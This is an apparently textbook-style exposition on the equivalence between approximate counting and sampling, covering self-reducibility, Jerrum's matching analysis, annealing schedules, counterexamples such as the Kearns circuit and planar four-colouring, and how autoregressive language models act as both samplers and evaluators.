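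Any other path to a solution would give the same answer. The path to 101 has shares 3/5, 1/3 and 1, whose product is again 1/5. Liu and Yin (2026), in *Approximating #BIS in exp(Õ(n^(1/3))) Time*, state the general rule for solutions with unequal weights: the total weight equals the weight of any one solution divided by the product of the conditional probabilities along its path. In effect, the program evaluates the probability of a single solution, which is 1/N. (The same product can estimate the probability of a text under a language model that only returns samples, as "Judging a clone's likelihoods" explains.)

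The choice of path does affect the error, because smaller shares take more samples to estimate accurately. With k samples, the estimate of a share s has a relative standard deviation of √((1 − s)/(sk)). For s = 1/2, 10,000 samples reduce this to 1%. For a share of one in a million, the same precision takes 10 billion samples. The sampler's bias adds to the error, and its tolerance δ limits only the absolute error in a share. A sampler with δ = 10⁻⁶ may therefore never output anything from a branch whose true share is 10⁻⁶, and the program would then divide by zero.

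The more common of two branches has a share of at least 1/2, and the most common of k branches has a share of at least 1/k. The program can pick the less common branch if the two are nearly equal, but this doesn't matter because both shares are then close to 1/2.

Step 3 relies on self-reducibility. The remaining instance belongs to the same problem, so the sampler works on it directly. Otherwise the program could only sample from the original instance and keep the outputs that begin with the right prefix. After 30 bits with shares of 1/2, it would keep about one output in a billion.

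### The proof for matchings

Jerrum works out the full error analysis for matchings in *Sampling and counting*. Number the edges of a graph G from 1 to m, and let Gᵢ be the graph that has only the first i of them. G₀ has no edges and exactly one matching, the empty one. Let ρᵢ be the fraction of matchings of Gᵢ that omit edge i. These are exactly the matchings of Gᵢ₋₁, so

number of matchings of G = 1/(ρ₁ρ₂…ρₘ).

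The program always takes the branch that omits edge i, without checking which branch contains more matchings. Removing edge i from a matching that contains it leaves a matching without it, and no two matchings that contain edge i give the same result. So at least half of the matchings omit edge i, and every ratio lies between 1/2 and 1.

The path with three edges is small enough to check by hand. Adding its edges one by one gives graphs with 1, 2, 3 and 5 matchings. The ratios of each count to the next are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/5, and their product is 1/5, the reciprocal of the path's 5 matchings.

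Let ε be the relative error we want in the count. Jerrum runs the sampler with tolerance δ = ε/6m. The probability μᵢ that a sample from Gᵢ omits edge i then differs from ρᵢ by at most ε/6m. Because ρᵢ is at least 1/2, this is a relative error of at most ε/3m. In the worst case all m biases have the same sign, and together they change the product by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). For m = 100 and ε = 0.1, the tolerance is 1/6,000. Making the tolerance this small adds little to the sampler's running time, which grows only with log(1/δ).

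For each ratio, the program draws s = 74m/ε² samples, rounded up, which is at most 75m/ε². The fraction that omit edge i is its estimate of μᵢ. To see that this is enough, count each sample as 1 if it omits the edge and 0 if not. Such a variable has mean μᵢ and variance μᵢ(1 − μᵢ). Dividing the variance by the squared mean gives the relative variance, 1/μᵢ − 1, which is at most 2 because μᵢ is at least 1/3. Averaging s independent samples divides it by s, so the relative variance of each estimated ratio is at most

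2/s ≤ ε²/(37m).

When we multiply independent estimates, their values of "1 + relative variance" multiply too. For the product of all m estimates this gives

1 + V ≤ (1 + ε²/(37m))ᵐ ≤ exp(ε²/37) ≤ 1 + ε²/36.

The standard deviation of the product is therefore at most ε/6 times its mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, the product differs from its mean by at most ε/3 times the mean with probability at least 3/4. Jerrum bounds this error by a factor of e^(ε/2) as well, so the final estimate is within a factor of e^ε of the true count. For ε = 0.1, the estimate is between 0.905 and 1.105 times the true count.

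With m = 100 edges and ε = 0.1, the limit of 75m/ε² is 750,000 samples per ratio, or 75 million for all 100 ratios. With 200 edges, the total limit is 300 million samples, while guessing on a path of that length takes nearly 10²¹.

These constants are larger than necessary. On the path with three edges, the recipe uses 22,200 samples per ratio. With an exactly uniform sampler, the relative variances of a single sample are 1, 1/2 and 2/3 for the three ratios, so the standard deviation of the result is about 1%. The program would typically return a number within about 0.05 of the true count, 5, although the guarantee only limits the error to 10%.

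A simpler proof requires each ratio to be accurate to within a factor of 1 ± ε/(3m), so that the product is accurate even if all the errors have the same sign. Vigoda shows that this takes on the order of m²/ε² samples per ratio and m³/ε² in total, ignoring logarithms. For a graph with a hundred edges, that is roughly a hundred times as many samples as Jerrum's version needs. Jerrum's version relies on independent sampling errors partly cancelling, so that a hundred errors of size ε/10 combine to about ε rather than 10ε. Vigoda credits the idea of applying Chebyshev's inequality to the whole product to Dyer and Frieze, who used it to estimate volumes. The sampler's bias may well have the same sign at every step, however, so the sampler's tolerance must still shrink like 1/m.

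### Improving a crude counter

With this reduction, samples from the Sinclair–Jerrum walk can turn a counter that is correct only to within a factor r into one with any desired relative error ε, as noted in the previous section. The factor r determines the time per sample, and ε determines the number of samples.

For 100 bits and r = 2, the walk takes roughly eight million steps per sample, and estimating the count to within 10% takes about 75 million samples. The total is about 6 × 10¹⁴ steps, and each step calls the counter unless the program has stored the answers. The running time is polynomial but too long to be practical. Halving the error ε multiplies the total by four, and doubling r multiplies it by about eight.

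Liu and Yin apply the same method to a much cruder counter. Their problem, #BIS, is to count the independent sets (sets of vertices with no edge between any two of them) of a bipartite graph. Nobody has found an efficient approximate counter for #BIS or proved that approximating it is NP-hard. Liu and Yin construct lower estimates of the extension counts that may be too small by a factor of eᵇ, where b grows with the graph. In the walk, these errors only lengthen the running time, by a factor of e^(O(b)).

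A smaller b speeds up the walk but makes each estimate slower. With the best choice of b, counting to a fixed accuracy on n vertices takes exp(O(n^(1/3) log^(4/3) n)) time. Goldberg, Lapinskas and Richerby's 2021 approximation algorithm takes about 2^(0.24n) time, and exact algorithms announced in 2026 have an exponent only slightly smaller than n.

### Exact counts

None of this gives an exact count. Counting matchings exactly is #P-complete, whereas sampling and estimating are both feasible in polynomial time, as Jerrum points out. Even a perfectly uniform sampler wouldn't close this gap, because rounding to the correct integer takes a relative error below 1/(2N). For the path of 100 edges, Jerrum's bound then gives about 2.6 × 10⁴⁸ samples, far more than the number of matchings. (A path is easy to count exactly by other means, but general graphs are not.)

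Aldous observes that one can, in principle, find the exact count by analysing the sampler's code. If a program produces a uniform random permutation of n objects after a bounded number of random choices, its code determines the probability p of the identity permutation, and the number of permutations is 1/p. But finding p is itself a counting problem.

Exactly counting the matchings or the independent sets of a graph is #P-complete. The number of matchings can be approximated efficiently, as with DNF formulas, but the number of independent sets in a general graph is intractable even to approximate, as with CNF formulas. Jerrum describes the boundary for independent sets when every vertex has at most d neighbours and a set of size k has weight λᵏ. Approximate counting is efficient if λ is below (d − 1)^(d−1)/(d − 2)^d and NP-hard if λ is above it. This critical value is 1.05 for d = 5 and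 0.76 for d = 6. Plain counting corresponds to λ = 1, so it can be approximated efficiently with up to five neighbours per vertex, but approximation is NP-hard once six are allowed.

### Fewer samples through annealing

The proof for matchings uses one ratio per edge, even though many of these ratios may be close to 1. Annealing methods keep the graph fixed and change the weights of its matchings. Each matching M has weight λ^|M|, where |M| is its number of edges, and Z(λ) is the total weight, which physicists call the partition function. Z(1) is the number of matchings, and Z(0) is 1 because only the empty matching has nonzero weight at λ = 0. The program lowers λ from 1 to 0 through a sequence of values, called the cooling schedule, and estimates the ratio between neighbouring values of Z. To estimate Z(λ′)/Z(λ), it draws matchings with probability proportional to λ^|M| and averages (λ′/λ)^|M|.

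The path with three edges has one empty matching, three matchings with one edge and one with two edges, so Z(λ) = 1 + 3λ + λ². With a single intermediate value, λ = 1/2, the ratios are Z(1/2)/Z(1) = 11/20 and Z(0)/Z(1/2) = 4/11. Their product is 1/5, found using two ratios instead of three.

Let q be an upper bound on the natural logarithm of the count, and h an upper bound on the average size of a random matching. The early schedules, beginning with Dyer, Frieze and Kannan's 1991 work on volumes, changed Z by at most a constant factor per step and used on the order of (q² log h)/ε² samples.

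Štefankovič, Vempala and Vigoda noticed in *Adaptive Simulated Annealing* (2006) that a tiny ratio is still easy to estimate if its relative variance is small. If nearly all matchings drawn at λ have the same size, then (λ′/λ)^|M| is nearly the same for all of them, and a few samples give a good average even if that average is e⁻¹⁰. Their algorithm uses samples to find how far it can safely lower λ at each point, so the schedule has only about √q steps, up to logarithmic factors. The total number of samples grows with the square of the number of steps, so it falls from about q² to about q.

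For matchings on n vertices, this cuts the asymptotic running time by a factor of about n. But the proven bound has a leading constant of 10¹⁰, so for 100 edges Jerrum's guarantee, which requires 75 million samples, is better.

An adaptive program must wait for one set of samples before it can choose the next value of λ. *Near-Optimal Parallel Approximate Counting via Sampling* (Harris, Kolmogorov and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, the "Tootsie Pop" algorithm. It draws one matching M at the current λ and multiplies λ by e^(−η/|M|), where η is a random number from the exponential distribution with mean 1. Until it reaches the end of the range, each step lowers ln Z by an exponentially distributed amount with mean 1, whatever the graph, so the steps are spread evenly on average in ln Z even though nobody can compute ln Z directly. By 2024, methods built on this idea needed only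 about q log h/ε² samples, but in about q successive rounds. Harris and colleagues reduced the number of rounds to three, or to one with an extra factor of log h in the number of samples.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Simulated Annealing for Partition Function Estimation*, removed the extra factor with a schedule fixed in advance. Štefankovič and colleagues had proved that a fixed schedule with bounded relative variance at every step must have on the order of q log h steps in the worst case, and this one does. Guo and colleagues reduce the number of samples per step by bounding the variance of the whole product directly, which shows that the contributions of neighbouring steps largely cancel. About 305/ε² samples per step are then enough, however many steps there are, whereas Jerrum's proof needs 74m/ε² per ratio.

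| Method | Samples, up to a constant | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Early fixed schedules | q² log h/ε² | 1 |
| Štefankovič and colleagues | q/ε², times powers of log q and log h | about √q |
| Later adaptive methods, up to 2024 | q log h/ε² | about q |
| Harris and colleagues, fixed schedule | q log² h/ε² | 1 |
| Harris and colleagues, adaptive schedule | q log h/ε² | 3 |
| Guo and colleagues | q log h/ε² | 1 |

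For a graph with 100 edges and at most 101 vertices, q = 100 ln 2 (about 69) and h = 50 are safe bounds. The new schedule then has about 390 steps, and estimating the count to within 10% takes about 12 million samples instead of 75 million. With 10,000 edges and at most 10,001 vertices, it takes about 2 billion samples instead of 750 billion.

Guo and colleagues also prove that even an adaptive algorithm needs on the order of min(q log h, q²)/ε² samples in the worst case if it uses only the sizes of the sampled matchings. Their method matches this bound whenever log h is at most q, which is true in most applications.

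Annealing requires samples at every intermediate λ, while the 1986 reduction requires only near-uniform samples from smaller instances. For matchings, efficient samplers exist at every λ.

A fixed schedule has another advantage when one algorithm must track many partition functions at once. The standard algorithm for the permanent, which for a matrix of zeros and ones is the number of perfect matchings in a bipartite graph, involves n² + 1 partition functions. A short schedule fitted to one of them may not suit the others, and Štefankovič and colleagues saw this as an obstacle to extending their method to the permanent. *An Õ(n³)-time FPRAS for the Permanent* (2026) uses the schedule of Guo and colleagues, which doesn't depend on the partition function, and gives an algorithm that runs in roughly cubic time.

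The total running time also depends on how long each sample takes. Miao and Yin (2026), in *Sampling Matchings in Near-linear Time*, analyse a random walk that picks an edge at random and adds or removes it where possible. They prove that on any graph the walk is close to its target distribution after about m steps, up to logarithmic factors. Annealing with about n/ε² independent samples would therefore take about mn/ε² time. Miao and Yin reduce this to about n²/ε² by using a second walk that picks edges at rates learned from the first, and by taking observations along a single run. In a dense graph m is of order n², so estimating the number of matchings to a fixed accuracy takes about as long as reading the graph, up to logarithmic factors.

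## Checking that the equivalence applies

The counting procedure in the previous section works only if the sampler can also handle the smaller instances further down the tree. Before applying the equivalence to a new problem, one should therefore check four conditions:

1. Solutions are short, and a fast program can verify them.
2. Fixing the opening symbols of a solution leaves an instance of the same family, no longer than the original, and a fast program can write that instance down.
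3. The sampler or counter works on every instance that can arise in this way.
4. At every step, the branch that the program takes holds a fair share of the solutions, at least one over some polynomial in the input size.

Only counting with a sampler requires each chosen branch to contain a large enough share of the solutions. This condition holds automatically when the program fixes one symbol at a time and follows the most common branch.

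### A circuit that is easy to run and hard to evaluate

Kearns and colleagues consider a family of distributions that seems to refute the theorem. Each distribution is generated by a circuit in which every output bit is the "or" of at most three random input bits. Anyone can sample from it by tossing coins and evaluating the gates, but computing the probability of a given output is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in #P.

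The proof is a reduction from counting the solutions of monotone 2-CNF formulas, which have two variables per clause and no negations, like the five-solution formula. For formulas in n variables, the circuit has an input bit xi for each variable and an input bit zij for each of the ℓ = n(n − 1)/2 possible clauses (xi or xj). Each possible clause also has two output bits:

- wij = zij
- yij = zij or xi or xj

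Given a formula f with N solutions, let v be the output in which every yij is 1, and wij is 0 if the clause (xi or xj) appears in f and 1 if it doesn't. To produce v, every zij must match the required wij, which happens with probability 2^(−ℓ). Every yij must also be 1. If zij = 1, this holds automatically, so a clause that is not in f imposes no condition. If zij = 0, it holds only when xi or xj is 1, which is exactly what the clause demands. Since the x bits are independent of the z bits,

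P(v) = 2^(−ℓ) · N/2ⁿ.

Multiplying P(v) by 2^(ℓ+n) gives N. For the five-solution formula, the circuit has six inputs and six outputs, and P(v) is 1/8 · 5/8 = 5/64.

With 100 variables, drawing an output takes 5,050 coin tosses and 9,900 gates. The circuit depends only on n, and the formula affects only v. So even with unlimited effort to prepare a separate evaluator for each n, the evaluators would have to be impractically large, unless circuits of polynomial size can solve every problem in #P.

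This alone doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns approximate counting, but P(v) is also hard to approximate. The formula corresponds to a graph with a vertex for each variable and an edge for each clause. The variables that a solution sets to 0 form an independent set, and every independent set comes from exactly one solution. Approximating the number of independent sets in a general graph is NP-hard, so approximating P(v) to within a small relative error is too. The distribution therefore has a perfect generator but very probably no evaluator, even an approximate one.

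### Whole outputs and outputs with a given prefix

Running the circuit produces whole outputs, but the reduction needs outputs that begin with a chosen prefix. For the five-solution formula, with the output bits in the order w12, w13, w23, y12, y13, y23, v is 010111. The conditional probabilities of its bits are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 3/4, 1 and 5/6, and their product is 5/64. Estimating the last factor requires samples that begin with 01011. In those samples, the x bits are a uniformly random solution of the formula (x1 or x2). In general, a sampler that worked after every prefix would have to draw random solutions of arbitrary monotone 2-CNF formulas, which is as hard as estimating how many solutions they have.

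Discarding the outputs with the wrong prefix is no way out. Someone who can see the circuit can set the z bits by hand, but must still wait for x bits that satisfy the clauses. If a formula has 500 clauses with no variables in common, random bits satisfy all of them with probability (3/4)⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁶³. (That formula is easy to solve one clause at a time, but formulas whose clauses share variables generally are not.)

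The puzzle can also be stated in terms of the four conditions. P(v) is proportional to the number of input strings on which the circuit outputs v. These strings are short and easy to verify, and fixing an input bit leaves a smaller circuit of the same kind, so only the sampler is missing. The theorem requires a sampler that takes v and returns random inputs that produce it, but running the circuit draws random inputs without controlling which output they produce.

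Knowing the circuit doesn't help either. Kearns and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that reconstructs it from samples, up to a renaming of the inputs. A gate with k inputs outputs 0 with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so a learner can infer the number of inputs to each gate from its output frequencies, and the number of distinct inputs to a group of gates from their joint frequencies. The learner can thus have a perfect generator for a distribution that it cannot evaluate.

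Access to prefixes also makes it much easier to test a sampler. Suppose a sampler should be uniform over all n-bit strings but only ever outputs a random half of them. Whole outputs give no sign of this until strings begin to repeat, which takes about 2^(n/2) samples, or 10¹⁵ for n = 100. Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Self-Reducible Samplers*, assume that the tester can fix any chosen bits and have the sampler draw the rest from its own conditional distribution. Their algorithm then estimates the sampler's total variation distance from a known distribution to within ζ, using about n²/ζ⁴ samples up to logarithmic factors. For n = 100 and ζ = 0.1, that is on the order of 10⁸. (A language model can continue any prefix, but it has no comparable way to sample texts with a given ending, as "Questions that next-token probabilities do not answer" explains.)

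An evaluator that handles only whole strings is just as limited. Let g be a one-to-one function on n-bit strings that is easy to compute but hard to invert, and let a distribution put all its probability on the one string y for which g(y) = c. Evaluating a string only requires applying g and comparing the result with c, but generating y from g and c requires inverting g. The evaluator gives the probability of each leaf of the prefix tree but no extension counts for the internal nodes. Naor, in *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation*, describes a class of distributions for which a learner can efficiently find an evaluator, but finding even an approximate generator is infeasible.

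### Colouring planar graphs

Some problems have an easy search task but cannot be reduced to smaller instances of the same problem. A planar graph is one that can be drawn on paper so that no edges cross. A four-colouring gives each vertex one of four colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Every planar graph has a four-colouring, and a polynomial-time algorithm can find one.

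Suppose we colour one vertex red and delete it. Its former neighbours may no longer be red, but a plain planar graph cannot record this restriction. For general graphs, Khuller and Vazirani, in *Planar Graph Coloring is Not Self-Reducible, Assuming P ≠ NP*, solve this simply by adding one vertex per colour and joining these vertices to each other, so that they all have different colours. To colour a vertex red, they delete it and join its neighbours to the vertex added for red. In a planar graph, the new edges may have to cross old ones.

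Khuller and Vazirani proved in 1991 that four-colouring planar graphs is not self-reducible if P ≠ NP and a solution is written as a list of colours, vertex by vertex. If it were self-reducible, a program could find the alphabetically first four-colouring in polynomial time. At each vertex, the program would try colours 1 to 4 in order and keep the first that leaves a solvable instance. It is easy to decide whether an instance is solvable.

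But finding the first colouring is NP-hard. Given any planar graph G, we can attach a new vertex to each of its vertices by a single edge and put the new vertices first in the list. If G has a three-colouring, the first colouring gives colour 1 to every new vertex and uses colours 2, 3 and 4 on G. Otherwise, every four-colouring gives colour 1 to some vertex of G, and the new vertex attached to it must have another colour. For example, if G is four vertices all joined to each other, the new vertices get colours 1, 1, 1 and 2. The first colouring therefore shows whether G has a three-colouring, and deciding that is NP-hard even for planar graphs.

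The result depends on how instances and solutions are encoded. Große, Rothe and Wechsung (2001), in *A Note on the Complexity of Computing the Smallest Four-Coloring*, show that it is almost trivial to construct other easy decision problems that fail in the same way. In one, an instance is a CNF formula together with a variable that appears unnegated in every clause. Setting this variable to 1 satisfies the formula, but setting it to 0 deletes it from every clause and can leave any CNF formula.

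### Enlarging the family

The usual fix is to let instances include the constraints that a fixed prefix places on the remaining choices. For colouring, we can give each vertex a list of permitted colours. When we fix a vertex's colour, we delete the vertex and remove that colour from its neighbours' lists, and the graph stays planar.

The drawback is that the sampler must now work for all lists. If every list is {2, 3, 4}, the problem is to three-colour a planar graph, so an efficient sampler for the larger family would solve an NP-hard problem. Allowing lists creates similar difficulty for a wide range of problems. An H-colouring of a graph G assigns each vertex of G to a vertex of a fixed graph H so that neighbours in G go to neighbours in H. If H consists of k vertices all joined to each other, these are the ordinary k-colourings. Galanis, Goldberg and Jerrum (2016), in *A Complexity Trichotomy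 for Approximately Counting List H-Colourings*, show that with lists allowed, counting H-colourings is trivial, equivalent to #BIS, or impossible to approximate efficiently unless NP = RP (unless every NP problem has an efficient randomised algorithm).

A smaller enlargement can keep the sampler efficient. Consider the graphs on four vertices a, b, c and d in which every vertex has exactly one neighbour. There are three, because a can be joined to b, c or d, and the other two vertices are then joined to each other. Ruling out the edge between a and b leaves two graphs, but the required degrees are still 1, 1, 1, 1, so a list of degrees cannot describe just the remaining two. *Approximate Counting of Graphical Realizations* (Erdős, Kiss and colleagues, 2015) adds a set of forbidden edges to the instance.

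If the program settles all the edges at one vertex before moving on to the next, the edges it has ruled out all meet at that vertex, so the sampler doesn't need to handle arbitrary sets of forbidden edges. Erdős and colleagues allow a star of forbidden edges like this one, plus at most one other forbidden edge per vertex. For bipartite graphs in which all vertices on one side have the same degree, they prove that a random walk still samples efficiently with these restrictions, which gives an approximate counter.

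Sometimes it is better to change what counts as a solution. In the ferromagnetic Ising model of magnetism, every vertex of a graph has spin up or down, and configurations in which neighbours agree have more weight. Jerrum and Sinclair had found an approximate counter for the total weight. But fixing spins one by one can leave a system that is no longer ferromagnetic, so their counter did not directly yield a sampler. Randall and Wilson, in *Sampling Spin Configurations of an Ising System*, choose edges instead of spins. Let Z(G) be the average of 2^(number of connected components) when each edge e of G is present independently with probability p(e). Up to a constant factor, this is the total weight of the spin configurations, and

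Z(G) = p(e) · Z(G with e contracted) + (1 − p(e)) · Z(G with e deleted).

Both smaller graphs are also ferromagnetic systems, so the counter works on them. The program uses it to draw a random set of edges, then gives each connected component a random spin. For two vertices and one edge with p = 1/2, Z is 1/2 · 2 + 1/2 · 4 = 3. The first term is for keeping the edge, so the program keeps it with probability 1/3, and the spins then agree. Otherwise they agree half the time, so the overall probability that they agree is 2/3.

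### Looser reductions

Khuller and Vazirani write that most known problems in NP are self-reducible, whereas Aldous suspects that exact examples are rare. These remarks are compatible because self-reducibility depends on the family of instances. Fixing part of a solution leaves a smaller problem, which usually stays within a broad family, such as all graphs. But efficient samplers often exist only for narrower families, such as dense graphs, and the smaller problem can fall outside these. Aldous cites regular graphs and the permanent as two cases where a cruder kind of reduction was enough.

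Such a reduction compares the instance with a related one instead of fixing a symbol, so it needs a proof that the shares are not too small. An exercise in *Sampling and counting* concerns colourings with q colours of a graph in which every vertex has fewer than q neighbours. As with matchings, the program adds the edges one at a time. A new edge between u and v rules out the colourings in which u and v have the same colour. In each of these, u has at most q − 2 other neighbours, so u can be given a colour that differs from theirs and from v's, which produces a colouring that the new edge allows. Giving u the colour of v reverses this change, so different ruled-out colourings produce different allowed ones, and at least half of the colourings survive each new edge. Since removing edges keeps a graph planar, a sampler for four-colourings of planar graphs with at most three neighbours per vertex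 yields a counter, despite the result of Khuller and Vazirani.

With more neighbours, the shares can be tiny. Suppose 100 vertices are each joined to both u and v, and the program adds the edge between u and v last. Before this step, 4 · 3¹⁰⁰ four-colourings give u and v the same colour and only 12 · 2¹⁰⁰ give them different colours, so the step keeps about 7 in 10¹⁸. If the program adds that edge first, every step keeps at least two thirds of the colourings.

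*Approximating the Permanent* (Jerrum and Sinclair, 1989) gives a method for counting the perfect matchings of a bipartite graph with n vertices on each side (the permanent). The method uses edge weights, as in annealing, to estimate the ratio of the number of matchings with k edges to the number with k − 1 edges, for each k. This ratio falls as k grows, so the critical ratio is the last one, of perfect matchings to near-perfect ones, which leave two vertices unmatched. The method is efficient exactly when the near-perfect matchings outnumber the perfect ones by at most a polynomial factor. This holds if every vertex has at least n/2 neighbours, and for almost every bipartite graph that has a perfect matching. The paper also gives an efficient randomised test for the condition.

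It fails for a chain of 20 squares with an extra vertex at each end, all joined in a line by single edges that meet each square at two neighbouring corners. This graph has only one perfect matching. If the two end vertices are left unmatched, each square can be matched in two ways, giving more than a million near-perfect matchings.

*The switch Markov chain for sampling irregular graphs* (2014) recounts how Jerrum and Sinclair used a construction of Tutte's to reduce sampling graphs with given degrees, including regular graphs, to sampling perfect matchings in a larger graph. In one version, each vertex becomes a group with one port for each other vertex it could be joined to, plus enough fillers to match the ports it doesn't need. For four vertices of degree 1, each group has three ports and two fillers. Each of the three possible graphs then corresponds to the same number of perfect matchings,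 2⁴ = 16 out of 48.

A looser reduction may work in only one direction. Dyer, Goldberg and Jerrum (2002), in *Counting and sampling H-colourings*, prove that for every fixed H, an efficient sampler for H-colourings yields an approximate counter. Galanis, Goldberg and Jerrum (2015), in *Approximately Counting H-Colourings is #BIS-Hard*, point out that nobody has proved the converse for general H. They illustrate the difficulty with a graph in which the colour of one vertex determines which of two problems the rest of the colouring solves. A random colouring shows which problem that is and gives a random solution to it. An approximate counter only estimates the total number of solutions to both problems, which gives little information about either one.

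## Reading samples and likelihoods off one autoregressive model

The circuit of Kearns and colleagues is easy to run, but the probability of a particular output is very probably infeasible to compute, because no efficient method gives the probability of each bit conditional on the bits before it. An autoregressive model computes exactly these conditional probabilities, so the same program can both generate samples and evaluate their likelihoods.

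### One table for both tasks

Consider a toy language model with two ordinary tokens, a and b, and an end marker, a special token that closes the text. Its next-token probabilities after three prefixes are:

| Prefix | a | b | end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| a | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| a b | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

To generate a text, the program finds the row for the current prefix, draws a token according to the probabilities in that row, appends it, and repeats until it draws the end marker. To compute the likelihood of a given text, it uses the same rows to look up the probability of each token given the tokens before it, then multiplies these probabilities.

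| Row | Generating | Evaluating "a b end" |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | The random number 0.41 lies between 0 and 0.6, so append a | The next token is a: 0.6 |
| a | 0.72 lies between 0.3 and 0.8, so append b | The next token is b: 0.5 |
| a b | 0.93 lies above 0.8, so append end | The next token is end: 0.2 |
| Result | The text "a b end" | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06 |

In practice, programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. Here the natural logarithms are −0.51, −0.69 and −1.61, which sum to −2.81. A text of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.1, has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A computer's standard number format rounds that to zero but can store its logarithm, about −2,303.

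Real models use a neural network to compute each row of such a table as needed. They don't store the table, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already allows ten billion two-token prefixes. Cho (2025) explains in *Machine Learning* that a single network can handle every position, so its number of parameters need not grow with the length of the text. For a given prefix, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of all of them. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

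This division makes every row add up to 1, which also normalises the distribution over whole texts. For texts of a fixed length n, adding up the probabilities over all choices of the last token leaves the probability of the first n − 1 tokens. Adding over the token before that leaves the probability of the first n − 2, and so on until the total is 1. The network therefore only has to sum over the 100,000 tokens of its vocabulary, rather than the 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens.

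Many other models can do at most one of the two tasks easily. Cho's examples include the variational autoencoder, which draws hidden random values and turns them into an output. Generating an output is easy, but finding its probability means adding up the contributions of all the hidden values that could have produced it, which is intractable. With a restricted Boltzmann machine, both tasks are hard. The model gives each output a score proportional to its probability, so we can compute how much more likely one output is than another, but the constant that turns scores into probabilities is intractable, and drawing samples takes a long random walk. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (Amini, Du and Cotterell, 2023) addresses the same difficulty for text that must have a certain property, such as being a review of an Italian restaurant. It multiplies a language model's probability for a text by a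 classifier's probability that the text has the property, and the missing constant is a sum over all possible texts.

### The network as a counter

Anari, Gao and Rubinstein (2024), in *Parallel Sampling via Counting*, connect autoregressive generation directly to the theorem of 1986. By the definition of conditional probability,

p(token | prefix) = P(text begins with prefix and token) / P(text begins with prefix).

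In the toy model, the probability that a text begins with "a" is 0.6, and the probability that it begins with "a b" is 0.3. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.5, the entry for "b" in the second row. These prefix probabilities correspond to extension counts, except that they measure the total probability of the texts below a node of the prefix tree instead of the number of solutions. A program that returns them is a counter in the sense of the theorem, and drawing one token after another is the descent from root to leaf that turns a counter into a sampler (see "Drawing a random solution with a counter"). In a language model, the trained network takes the place of the counter.

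With an approximate counter, the descent had to discard some of its results to correct for errors in the estimates. A language model can sample from its own distribution without this correction. An approximate counter may return 6 for a node whose two children have estimates of 1 and 2, but a language model's next-token probabilities cannot be inconsistent in this way. Whatever their values, they define a distribution over token sequences and are its exact conditional probabilities. That distribution may still differ from the one the model should imitate (see "Judging a clone's likelihoods").

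Evaluation doesn't need the reduction from counting to sampling either. If each token in a 1,000-token text has probability 1/2, estimating every factor from samples with a standard error of 1% would take ten million samples. The model gives the same probabilities directly in 1,000 rows.

If a model has learned the uniform distribution over a problem's N solutions, it assigns each one probability 1/N, so evaluating a single solution gives N. Xu and Sato show that for solutions of m symbols, a relative error of at most ε/(2m) in every conditional probability keeps the relative error in N within ε. For 100-bit solutions and a 10% error in N, each conditional probability may be off by at most one part in 2,000.

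### The cost of scoring and of generating

Most current language models can compute the probability of a text much faster than they can generate one of the same length. These models are transformers, networks that compute a vector for each position of a text from the vectors at other positions. Cho describes how causal masking makes this compatible with next-token prediction. The network sets the influence of all later positions to zero, so its probabilities for the token at each position depend only on the tokens before it. When the whole text is known in advance, the network can compute these probabilities for all positions at the same time, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes one pass.

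Generation can't work this way, because the row for the second token depends on what the first token turned out to be. Generating 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes, one after another. Programs save intermediate results for the earlier tokens, so each pass processes only one new token, and the total arithmetic is similar to that of scoring. But Xu and Sato point out that fetching the saved results from memory usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so much of the hardware's computing power goes unused.

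This advantage of scoring comes from the transformer, and not all autoregressive models have it. A recurrent network, an older design, updates a single internal state one token at a time. It must therefore process even a given text in order, so scoring takes as many successive steps as generating.

### Generating in fewer rounds

Modern hardware can process many prefixes at once, so parallel queries might speed up generation. Anari, Gao and Rubinstein measure generation time in rounds. In each round, the program sends the model a batch of queries and receives all the answers before it chooses the next batch. The number of queries in a batch may be any polynomial in the text length n. Ordinary generation takes n rounds with one query each.

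If every query must be a prefix, parallel queries help little in the worst case. Suppose the distribution gives all its probability to one random string of 1,000 bits. A query reveals the next bit only if its entire prefix is correct. With about a million queries per round, a program can try every continuation of up to 19 bits and learn the next 20 bits, so it needs 50 rounds. Squaring the number of queries per round, to about a trillion, would only halve the number of rounds. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a million queries per round reveal only two tokens. In general, the number of rounds for a string of length n is at least of order n, up to logarithmic factors.

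Speculative decoding speeds up generation by using the fact that ordinary text is more predictable than a random string. A small, fast model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which is faster than generating them one at a time. This works well in practice, but it doesn't guarantee a speedup for arbitrary distributions.

#### Fixing any subset of positions

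Some models can predict the token at any position from the tokens at any set of other positions. For these "any-order" models, Anari, Gao and Rubinstein found an algorithm that needs only about n^(2/3) rounds, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the distribution. It puts the positions in a random order and then repeats these steps:

1. For every open position, guess a token from its distribution given only the tokens fixed so far.
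2. For every open position, compute the distribution given the fixed tokens and all guesses that come earlier in the order, and draw a token again using the same random numbers.
3. Find the first position where the two draws differ. Fix the tokens up to and including that position, using the second draw there. If there is no such position, the text is complete.

Reusing the random numbers makes the two draws more likely to agree. In one version, the program draws a random number r(x) from the exponential distribution for every token x and picks the token with the smallest r(x)/p(x). If two distributions are at total variation distance d, the two picks differ with probability at most 2d/(1 + d). Once a token is fixed, it is the one that generating one token at a time, in the same order and with the same random numbers, would have produced, so parallel processing does not change the distribution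 of the output.

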